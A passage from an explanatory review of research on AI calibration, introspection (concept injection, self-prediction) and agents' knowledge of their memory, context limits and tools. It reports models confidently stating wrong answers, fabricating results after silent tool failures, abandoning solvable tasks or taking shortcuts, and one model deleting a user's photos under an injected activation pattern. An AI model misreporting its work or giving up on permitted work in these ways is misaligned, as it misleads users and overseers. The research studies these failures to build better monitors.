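The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, and the models and the volunteer tied at the top for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and the volunteer 70.5%. If each had stated those percentages as their confidence in every answer, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. Since their actual scores tied, the volunteer's confidence added more information about which answers were right. This was only one person, who had internet access and one minute per question.

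The best models stated 25% confidence on the supposedly unknowable questions but were right far more often, perhaps because some options were easy to rule out. Underconfidence is a safer mistake than overconfidence, but it shows that a model can state a sensible-looking number without using all the information it has.

A confidence estimate is of little use if the model answers even when the estimate is low. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it fails to answer correctly. In May 2026, Live in the Future reported rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

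GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and about 37% incorrectly, and declined the other 6%. If each correct answer earned 1 point and each wrong answer lost 3, it would have scored about −0.54 per question, worse than a model that declined every question. It might have declined more often if the instructions had included that penalty.

### Unfamiliar subjects

Calibration gets worse on unfamiliar subjects in almost every study that has checked. A model that learns how often it is right on one subject has no direct evidence of how often it will be right on another. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia and tested it on mathematics and code, it still helped to identify the questions the model could answer, but the probabilities were wrong. Damani and colleagues found the same pattern with calibration rewards. AUROC was almost the same on familiar and unfamiliar questions,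 at 0.69 and 0.68, but ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21.

Unsolved mathematical problems are an extreme case because no training data contain the answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that applies calculus to curved shapes. They told it to choose conjectures it had at least a 50% chance of settling and to give a probability for each. The model then tried to settle them, with web access and several copies working in parallel.

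The researchers excluded 13 problems that other work or the model had already solved, or that had flawed wording. On the remaining 87, the model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%), with computer-checked proofs.

| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
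| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model solved nine open conjectures, but its forecasts implied that it would solve about 54. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.51, and it would have had a better Brier score if it had stated 50% every time. According to Khaitan and colleagues, it repeatedly mistook a promising way to simplify a problem for a nearly complete proof.

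The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence. Because the model listed only problems that it rated at 50% or more, the list would tend to include problems whose chances it had overestimated and leave out those it had underestimated. The study can't show how accurate the model's estimates below 50% would have been.

The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.71, although nine successes are too few to measure the AUROC precisely. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time would do well to start with the highest-rated problems. Correcting the percentages is harder, because it took 87 attempts to find out how far off they were, and the same correction might not work in another field.

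## Whether a language model can read its own internal state

When a language model states 80% confidence, the number may come from a signal inside the network, or the model may have judged the question by its subject and wording, as an outsider would. For example, it could give a lower number for a question about an obscure date because such questions tend to be hard. The stated confidence could be equally accurate either way.

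Philosophers call direct knowledge of one's own mental state privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of a person who feels her own hunger, while others have to infer it from what she says and does. A machine has privileged access if it has information about its own state that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks.

A model can describe itself accurately without reading its internal state. As Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a model may correctly say it is a transformer, the usual design for such networks, only because it was trained to say so. Other self-reports are inferences that anyone could make from the same visible evidence. In an experiment described in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, researchers asked models to report their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their wording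 is. A model that had just written a "crazy" sentence on request generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting.

Privileged access would let a system detect faults that leave no trace in its output. The faulty Oxford flow meter, for example, soon gave normal-looking readings, and only an internal signal revealed the fault. Similarly, a language model might write a fluent answer after guessing at a crucial step, or after someone had tampered with its network. If the model has no information beyond its own text, it can detect the guess or the tampering no better than its user can.

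Two reviews from late 2026 reach similar conclusions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that models have privileged access to their own internal states for some tasks in favourable conditions, but that this ability is not reliable.

### Predicting its own answers

If a model can read its own internal state, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer hypothetical questions about itself, such as what the second character of its answer to a request would be. They then trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from records of its past behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it. The advantage appeared on simple tasks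 but not on more complex ones.

Llama may have done this by simulating its answer internally and then picking the second character. That would use information from inside the network, but it would be of little use for finding faults, because a faulty network would simulate the faulty answer.

The experiment drew two objections. A reader of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, an online post about the study, argued that a hypothetical question rephrases the original, so the model answers both with much the same processing. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, objected to the choice of comparison model. Models differ in their training data and design, so every model resembles itself more than any other, and a fair test needs a comparison model nearly identical to the one being tested.

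The study tested 21 openly available models. Some were nearly identical, including versions that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The researchers gave each model pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", and measured its preference both by the probability it assigned to each sentence and by its answer when asked which was better English. If a model has privileged access to its own internal state, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than those of a nearly identical model.

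The match depended on how similar the two models were, and comparing a model with itself added nothing beyond that similarity. Misunderstanding the question can't explain this, because the models were good at picking the grammatical sentence by either method. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, also found no advantage when a model was compared with itself.

The two results are compatible, since Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues did not. But the objection weakens the 17-point gap as evidence, because Llama 70B and GPT-4o are far from identical. *Introspective Coupling*, by Guo, Ruis and colleagues, better supports the idea that training can produce self-knowledge. They trained models to explain the predictions of other, similar models. The explanations often matched the trained model's own current behaviour better than that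 of the model it was meant to explain, which imitation alone would not produce. This happened only while the two models stayed similar enough.

### Games that need no self-report

Language models learn from a great deal of human writing about inner life, so they can sound introspective even when they aren't. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore ignored what models say about themselves and used a method from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a difficult trial.

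In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model can answer each question or pass it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. The aim is for the team to get as many right answers as possible. A model with a usable confidence signal should give its teammate the questions it would get wrong itself. Ackerman could identify those questions because he had tested each model on them beforehand.

A model could also play fairly well by judging which questions look hard, without reading its own internal state. Ackerman controlled for this statistically, using each question's topic and length, human difficulty ratings where he had them and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these controls, the correlation between choosing to answer a question and having got it right earlier was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions.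 When he used the model's earlier uncertainty instead of its correctness, the best correlation was almost 0.5. Newer models generally did better, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than its better member, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can work out what it would say. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer. The instructions tell it that the answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. Since any change of wording alters some answers, Ackerman ran the game again with a neutral message saying that the first response was lost in transmission. The score is:

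score = (change rate when told "wrong" − change rate when told "lost") ÷ (100% − change rate when told "lost")

If a model changes 50% of its answers in the game and 20% after the neutral message, it scores 30 ÷ 80, or about 0.38. The best models changed their answers about half as often as they should have.

A model might also change its answers by picking at random, choosing something implausible or becoming more erratic. Ackerman tested for all three, and only GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 had results on both question sets that these explanations could not account for. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same games, found that when four models changed their answers, they chose the option they had previously ranked second in 44% to 73% of cases, compared with the 33% expected from a random choice among the other three options.

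The games suggest that models sometimes use a weak internal signal. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that altering Gemma's internal confidence changed how often it declined to answer. But Ackerman could not rule out every outside cue, and neither game tests whether a model can detect a disturbance in its own network.

### Concept injection

Testing for that requires researchers to change the network's internal activity while leaving the text alone, which amounts to fault injection. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, did this with the company's Claude models:

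1. He recorded the network's activity after a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for the same request about other words. The difference is a pattern that represents bread.
2. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one.
3. While the model processed the question and replied, he added the pattern to the activity in one layer of the network:

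altered activity = original activity + strength × pattern

4. A second model graded the reply. To succeed, the reply had to be coherent, report an injection and name the right concept. It also had to report the injection before mentioning the concept.

The order matters because a model with the bread pattern added tends to write about bread. It could then infer the injection from its own words, as any reader could.

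Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though an underlying rate of up to about 3% could still produce that result. Injection did not make the model answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so a general bias toward yes doesn't explain its successes.

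In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed", although the injected concept was the ocean. With stronger injections, the concept took over the reply or the text became garbled. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, two of 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the injection. This figure matters more for a fault monitor than the 20%, because a model with a real fault won't have been told that someone may be causing it.

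Another experiment tested whether models use their earlier internal activity when nobody asks them to introspect. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into one of Opus 4.1's replies, where it made no sense, and the model called the word an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's internal activity before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer depended on that activity as well as on the text. The result also shows that tampering with the activity can corrupt the model's report.

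### How the network produces the report

Later research looked for the parts of the network that turn an injection into a report. In Gemma 3 27B, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) identifies a set of "gates" that promote the answer "no" by default. Features in earlier layers respond to the injection and suppress the gates, so the model can answer "yes". Different concepts activate different early features, but these act on many of the same gates.

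The ability to detect an injection comes from training after pre-training. After pre-training alone, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials with one and 42% of trials without one, so its reports did not distinguish the two. OLMo 3.1 32B still could not distinguish them after learning to imitate good answers. It first did so when developers next trained it on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other.

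Later training also seems to suppress the ability, perhaps by teaching models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the activity pattern that drives refusals, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. With that false alarm rate, nearly all alarms about rare faults would be false. A small trained adjustment worked better. It raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts with no meaningful increase in false alarms.

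Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a task that needs no grader. The model sees ten labelled words, and the researchers alter its activity at one of them or at none. Its answer must be the label of the altered word or "none". The text is identical every time, so it contains no clue. These are averages over six ways of labelling the words:

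| Model | Named the right word | Answered "none" when nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Performance also depended heavily on the labels. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama reported a change in 87% of the trials in which nothing had changed.

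The researchers traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads, the units that carry information from one place in the text to another. One group influences whether the model reports a change, and the other helps select the word. When the researchers combined the first group's output from one trial with the second group's output from another, the answer usually matched the trial that supplied the second group's output. Resetting the first group suppressed the report even when the second group's output still contained the location. A general tendency to say yes would not explain why the two groups have different effects.

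The task may be easier than it looks, though. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B and trained a probe to find it from the network's activity. Early in pre-training, the probe was right 98% of the time, while the model's own answers were at the chance level of 11%. In the released base model, the figures were 99% and 90%. Even in an untrained network with random parameters, the probe was right 37% of the time.

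The injected pattern was four times the size of the network's typical activity, and a disturbance that large leaves traces that spread through later layers without any training. Locating it is therefore weak evidence that a model could report something subtler, such as whether it had guessed at a step. The result was also fragile, since the model's accuracy fell from 90% to 38% when Rubin and colleagues injected the pattern a few layers later.

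### An alarm without a diagnosis

A model can detect a change to its internal state without identifying what changed. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected 54% of injections but named the right concept in only 14% of trials. For Llama, the figures were 32% and 13%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials that had none (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

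The wrong guesses had little to do with the concepts the researchers had injected. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but have no reliable information about what it is. The correct guesses may come from the injection itself, which makes a model more likely to mention the injected concept whether or not it has identified it.

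Their controls also showed some bias towards "yes". In trials with an injection at one layer and strength, Qwen said 29% of the time that it could feel its hands, and 16% of the time it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it gave either of those answers, so the bias doesn't explain the whole effect at that setting. With injections at many other layers, it was just as likely to report an injection into a different model as into itself.

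Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for calling a result introspection. First, the model must not be able to pass the test using the input alone. Second, its report must come from network activity that represents the model's own state, not directly from the state itself. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activity exceeds a threshold, which could be highly accurate but would fail the second condition.

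Some earlier experiments failed the first condition. Researchers sorted sentences into groups according to a model's internal activity, showed the model some examples and asked it to sort new ones. Success did not establish that the models had access to that activity, because simple classifiers that received only the input words did as well or better. When Singh and colleagues defined the groups by a pattern of activity unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the models did little better than they would have by always choosing the most common group.

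Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection meets the first condition, since the input is the same with and without the injection. But they object that a model may only be detecting that something is odd. To test this, they left the network's internal activity alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which could tell injections from normal trials, often reported an injection here too. The models still confused the two kinds of change when "altered input" was one of the possible answers. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models Lindsey used, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter their internal activity.

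Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection. They count a report as introspective if a change inside the network causes it without passing through the text. Odd input can't explain their results, because the input never varied.

Much of this disagreement is about what the word means. An engineer can accept the threshold rule, because a residual check on an airliner is useful even if it doesn't represent itself in any deeper sense. But confusing altered input with altered activity is a practical problem, because it is a failure to isolate the fault, and the right response depends on which of the two was altered. A user can rewrite a strange prompt, but should stop using a network that someone has tampered with.

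### States that never reach the report

Models can also fail to report a state that is clearly present. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) used an activity pattern that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other feelings. The study did not address whether models feel anything. Ferrara added the pattern to models with 7 to 32 billion parameters while they did ordinary writing tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed and gave them five answers to choose from, one of which was pain.

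Injecting a pattern into a model changes what it writes, so the model could name the injected state just by reading its own text. To control for this, Ferrara also showed each model that text with the pattern switched off. Any advantage with the pattern on would have to come from the internal state, and he found almost none. The largest model, Qwen2.5 32B, never named the injected pain in 2,880 trials.

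The information was still present in the network's activity, where a probe reading it just before the report could tell pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. The pattern also changed what the models did. When Qwen2.5 32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a lamp, it deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials with the pain pattern and in no more than 29% with the sadness pattern.

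The models rarely named pain even when the pattern was kept on throughout, which suggests that asking too late, after it had been switched off, does not explain the earlier result. They named pain in at most 1.9% of trials at about the strength that had changed behaviour in previous research, and the Qwen models named it in at most 3.9% at a higher strength. Unaltered models that read the same Qwen answers as someone else's writing recognised pain in 15% to 79% of them. Here the outside observer had better information than the model itself, which is the reverse of privileged access.

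After brief training, the models began to report the injected state, and did so correctly on all 40 new tasks, even though the text gave no clue. But when Ferrara trained them on some states and tested them on others, they named the new ones in 0% to 6% of trials. Like the A330's built-in tests, the trained reports covered only the conditions that people had included in advance.

A model may fail to report a state because the network stores it where the processes that put information into words can't use it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) reports signs of this in a version of Qwen3 32B trained to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Each character had random preferences, such as how much the noise and price of a washing machine mattered, so the model could not infer them from common sense. The researchers never trained it to describe the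 preferences.

Early in training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its descriptions of the preferences had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, and the information about preferences had moved to earlier layers. When the researchers forced a smaller model to store its preferences in the early layers, its descriptions improved too.

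They then compared which parts of the network mattered for choosing and which for describing. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the similarity averaged 0.34 in 32 models whose descriptions were accurate and 0.08 in 32 whose descriptions were not. An engineer with access to the network might therefore be able to check whether a self-report draws on the process it describes. Singh and colleagues note that the reports in an earlier experiment of this type might have come from stored knowledge about the preferences, not from monitoring them as the model ran. Stored knowledge is enough to report a stable preference, but it would not change when a new fault appeared.

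## What models know about their own memory, tools and limits

An agent depends on its memory and tools, and both can change during a task. A stored file may go out of date, a search tool may return only half its results, or the software that runs the agent may delete the start of a long conversation to make room. A model could read its own internal state perfectly and still miss all of these problems, because they occur outside the network.

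### Three places for memory

Some of a model's memory is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. The weights hold facts such as the capital of France, but the model has no list of what they contain. It can write a fluent answer whether or not it learned the fact, so it needs to estimate whether it did.

Other memory is in the context window, which is all the text the model can process at once. Instructions, tool descriptions, the conversation, tool results and the model's own reply share this space. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* puts the limit for the company's leading models at up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model cannot see anything outside the window. The model therefore needs to know whether the software has dropped or shortened something the user said earlier.

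A model can't easily tell from the remaining text whether earlier messages have been deleted, because a deletion need not leave a gap. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, some chat programs remove the oldest messages first, so a model could deny receiving an instruction that the user gave. Newer Claude models return an error when the text is too long instead of silently cutting it. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the context window fills, even for text that stays in it, an effect known as context rot.

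An agent can also keep notes in an external store, such as a folder or database. Notes last between sessions, but a note that was true in March may be false in June, so the agent needs to know each note's date and source. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, point out that a good store is no help if the agent fails to reconcile new information with old. They propose testing this by planting facts that contradict later ones, or by extending a session past the context window, and checking whether the agent detects the problem without a prompt. They have not yet run these tests.

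### Whether a model has learned a fact

Psychologists call knowledge of one's own memory metamemory. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* by asking models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, asking whether they knew each answer. This kept a model from basing its judgment on an answer it had just written.

The score compares how often the model said "yes" to questions it answered correctly with how often it said "yes" to those it got wrong:

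score = z("yes" rate on right answers) − z("yes" rate on wrong answers)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A score of 0 means the judgments carry no information, 1 is moderate and 2.5 is close to perfect. The "yes" rates below follow from Park and colleagues' published figures.

| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
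| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |

Gemini's judgments matched its results on 91% of questions, the highest of the three models, but mostly because it was usually right and nearly always said "yes". Claude said "no" more often, yet it correctly answered 82% of the questions it said "no" to. None of the three models' judgments would be a reliable guide to when to look something up.

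It may be even harder for models to predict what they will remember later. Liu and colleagues describe experiments in which GPT models largely failed at this, though newer models may do better.

Training can improve metamemory. Park and colleagues made many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy, and moved the model towards the better ones. A right answer earned one point and an accurate "yes" or "no" earned another, so a model couldn't gain by getting questions wrong on purpose. The score of Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, rose from 0.29 to 1.02. This was higher than the score of any of the commercial models, although Qwen answered only 51% of the questions correctly.

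To test whether the small model had only learned which subjects tend to be easy, the researchers first taught models some invented facts and then trained their metamemory on ordinary trivia. The models' judgments about the invented facts improved too, which familiarity with a subject can't easily explain.

### Room left in the context window

A model has to estimate how full its context window is unless the surrounding software supplies a token count. *Context Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which three models estimated the length of 50 inputs. GPT-5.4 came closest, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low. Including a token count in the text helped, especially close to the question.

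Some developers therefore provide a gauge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives its total allowance at the start and an update after each tool call, for example that it has used 35,000 of 200,000 tokens and has 165,000 left. *ContextBudget* (2026) describes a gauge that also looks ahead. Before the agent loads a tool's result, the software calculates:

room left = window − 1,000 (safety margin) − current text − waiting result

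If an agent has a context window of 200,000 tokens, has used 150,000 and is about to receive a result of 60,000, it will exceed the window by 10,000 tokens. An agent that calculates this in advance can shorten its history before the result arrives.

A model's wrong estimate of its remaining context can spoil work that would otherwise have succeeded. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and gave very precise wrong numbers. When it estimated that it was near the limit, it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, even with plenty of room. Cognition's engineers prevented this by enabling a context window of a million tokens but capping use at 200,000. This improved the agent's behaviour by making its information about its limit less accurate, so it is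 a poor long-term substitute for a correct estimate.

A gauge shows how much room is left but not how much the task will need. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) studied estimates of that need using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the researchers could set the difficulty exactly. They gave six models 270 puzzles that needed between 7 and 4,095 moves, all of which would fit within the models' token limits.

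Models often gave up anyway, writing that the solution would be too long. This accounted for 73% of failures by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66% by DeepSeek R1, but only 11% by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% by Gemini 2.5 Flash. In runs where models wrote that the solution would be too long, they overestimated the tokens required by about 24%. In the other runs they underestimated by 19%. The researchers argue that overestimating leads models to give up, but they asked for the estimates after each attempt had ended, so the experiment can't show which came first. Training on successful solutions that contained no such statements about length cut the problem by more than half.

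Agents on longer tasks tend to err in the other direction. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, recorded five models working on four kinds of task, including software repairs and managing a warehouse. They then replayed each run and asked the same model, at every step, for a range that would contain the remaining cost, or for a statement that the task was now impossible. A range that missed the true cost scored zero. Otherwise:

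score = 1 − (width of the range ÷ true remaining cost), or zero if that is negative

If 1,000 tokens remained, a range of 900 to 1,200 would score 0.7, while a range of 500 to 1,500 would score zero because it is too wide. This scoring prevents a model from doing well by always giving an enormous range, a danger navigation engineers also face with protection levels.

Even for the best combination of model and task, the estimated ranges contained the true cost only about half the time. In all 20 combinations, underestimates were more common than overestimates. On runs that eventually failed, models usually still rated the task as possible after using 60% of the budget, and they tended to warn of failure only in the last fifth. Stopping a run when the model declared the task impossible still saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage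 points.

### Resuming from a summary

When a context window fills, the agent's software usually replaces older text with a summary. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) says a summary should preserve whatever matters for later decisions, but it is hard to judge in advance what will matter. Cognition found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's own notes sometimes paraphrased a task and left out important details. An agent that relied on those notes did worse because it had no sign that anything was missing.

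Suppose an agent is rewriting an online shop's refund function. It runs 48 tests, and one fails because refunds in foreign currencies come out wrong. The agent edits a different part of the function, and then its context window fills up. The software replaces the history with a summary that includes the line "Refund function rewritten and tests run."

The agent resumes with no trace of the failure in view. The summary is true, and nothing in it suggests a problem, so the agent may well move on to the next job. Asking it whether any test failed wouldn't help, because it has only the summary to answer from. An accurate model of its memory would contain the source and age of each item, and would flag three problems:

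| Question | In the summary | What the memory model would flag |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tests pass? | "Tests run" | The summary gives no result |
| What is the evidence? | Nothing | The test output has left the window, but a log is still on disk |
| Is the result current? | Nothing | The agent edited the code after the tests ran |

The agent could then open the log, find the failed test, and run all 48 tests again on the current code. It would need to rerun them even if the log showed 48 passes, because those results came from an older version of the function.

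Ordinary software could keep this record by noting when each test ran, when each file changed and which text it removed. The Oxford flow meter similarly marked a corrected reading BLURRED so that the controller wouldn't treat it as a normal measurement.

### Tools that fail without an error

A model's tools are usually listed in its context window, so it can report them by reading the list. Deciding when to use a tool is harder, because it depends on whether the model could manage without it. Liu and colleagues describe a probe of a network's internal activity that improved these decisions, but the model couldn't make the same judgment by itself.

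A tool on the list may also be broken. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, deliberately broke tools while six models worked through 24 tasks involving files, travel bookings, share trading and other services. In some trials the tool produced an error message because it timed out, disappeared or no longer accepted the old name of a setting. In others it returned a believable but wrong result, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. A separate model then read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

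| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An error message | 91.3% |
| A believable wrong result | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

The last row makes the second row much less impressive. Most alarms are false when faults are rare, as with aircraft monitors. If one result in 100 were wrong, only about 2% of the alarms from an agent with these rates would be real.

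Telling two of the models to check every result made no clear difference. Kraishan contrasts this with an earlier experiment in which a short warning helped. The models in that experiment only had to judge a single result, whereas his agents had to spot the fault during a longer task.

A missed fault can end up in the agent's answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, caused nine types of fault in real files, databases and a local web server, and compared the final answers of four agents with the truth. In 2,100 runs, between 6% and 26% of each agent's answers were wrong but stated as fact. The type of fault mattered more than the choice of agent. Three of the nine show the range:

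| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | No answer, or admitted failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results cut short | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the real $48,750. In 84 of the 307 runs where results were meant to be shortened, there was nothing to cut, so the rate for this fault would probably be higher if it had removed something every time.

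The two studies tested reasoning in different ways, and their results seem to conflict. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from reasoning in writing, the same agents' rate of wrong answers rose by 8.3 percentage points. Kraishan compared separate models and found that those trained to reason noticed a share of faults 9.3 percentage points lower than similar models without that training. Neither result supports relying on a reasoning model alone to find faulty tools.

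For some faults, checks written in ordinary code work better than a model's judgment. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that recalculated totals and checked whether the figures in an answer appeared in the tools' results, while a stronger model looked for other mistakes. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and wrong answers stated as fact fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. An earlier version, which asked a model whether each answer was made up, rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

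But recalculating the $32,000 would not reveal the missing rows, because it is the right total for the rows that arrived. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) makes the general point that when a wrong response is internally consistent, no check of the response alone can expose it. The software needs something to compare the response with, such as a separate count of the rows in the table. The difference between that count and the number of rows that arrived is a residual, like those in an aircraft.

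Such faults also occur without anyone causing them. The same study tested 15 public services that supply research data to other programs. Eleven returned a result that looked successful but was wrong for at least one plausible mistake in a request. For example, some ignored a filter if its name was misspelled, so a request for one year's papers could return papers from every year.

### Choosing a weaker specialist

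A working tool can still be the wrong choice if the model would do better without it. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents four tasks and access to specialist scientific models. On three of the tasks, the specialist was much better than the agent's own model. The fourth was a set of 152 multiple-choice astronomy questions, and the specialist was AstroSage, a smaller model trained on the subject. AstroSage got 67.1% right, while the agent's own model could get 96.7% right by answering directly.

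The agents used AstroSage in 99.8% of 2,160 runs. They scored 68.5% on average, which means they got about 104 questions right when they could have got 147.

The instructions account for some of this. In three-quarters of the runs, they named AstroSage as the specialist for the task, which an agent could reasonably take as advice to use it. But almost all the agents whose instructions didn't mention AstroSage still found and used it. The pattern also appeared in medicine, where agents used a specialist weaker than their own model in every run.

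Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that agents may assume a specialist is better than a general model, or may never test their own answers. In a further experiment, results on the astronomy task hardly improved even when agents could check the score of their current answers at any time. An agent that sees a score of 67% can't tell from it that another method would reach 97%. To find out, it would have to answer some questions itself and compare the two scores.

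### Self-descriptions that go out of date

Developers collect a model's training text before they train it, so its descriptions of language models are of earlier ones. A model trained on many statements that language models can't open web pages may repeat this about itself, even when it has a working browser. It may also give an older model's context window size or weaknesses as its own. Developers can correct some of these descriptions in later training, but the model may change again afterwards.

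In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught new facts to seven open models and tested how this affected each model's judgment of which questions it could answer. All seven answered more questions correctly afterwards, but in six of them the judgment became less accurate. In the worst affected, Qwen2.5 3B, answer accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, while the AUROC of its judgments fell from 0.74 to 0.52, barely better than guessing.

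After learning new facts, some models kept declining questions they could now answer, and others claimed they could answer questions they still got wrong. Retraining their judgment of what they could answer fixed this, but only temporarily. In another experiment, which updated a model three times, the AUROC of judgments trained only after the first update fell from 0.80 to 0.75, while judgments retrained after each update stayed at about 0.80.

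Developers can correct many of a model's outdated descriptions of itself without retraining by using a system prompt, the instructions they place at the start of the context window. The prompt can give the model's name, today's date, the size of the window and the tools available. Developers can look up these facts, but someone has to measure how often the model succeeds at a particular job.

A record of measured performance can supply that information. For the astronomy questions, the record would need only two lines: 97% for the agent's own model and 67% for AstroSage. Wiedmann and colleagues did not test whether agents would follow such a record, but the software could also use it to choose between the two directly.

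The record has to describe the whole system, since the same model may perform differently with other tools or instructions. For this reason, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing systems with their built-in tools. They also recommend using private questions that could not have appeared in the training text. Each job should be tested more than once. When Wiedmann and colleagues ran agents five times in each setting, 42% of settings had both finished and unfinished runs. They estimate that a reliable comparison takes about five runs per setting. A developer would need to repeat those runs whenever the model, its tools or its instructions changed.

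## Agents judging their own progress and success, 2025 to 2026

Once a model has answered a question, whether the answer is right is already settled. But when an agent is halfway through repairing a program, the result still depends on steps it hasn't taken, and each step changes the files it is working on. To estimate its chance of success, the agent has to predict its own later behaviour and revise the estimate as the situation changes.

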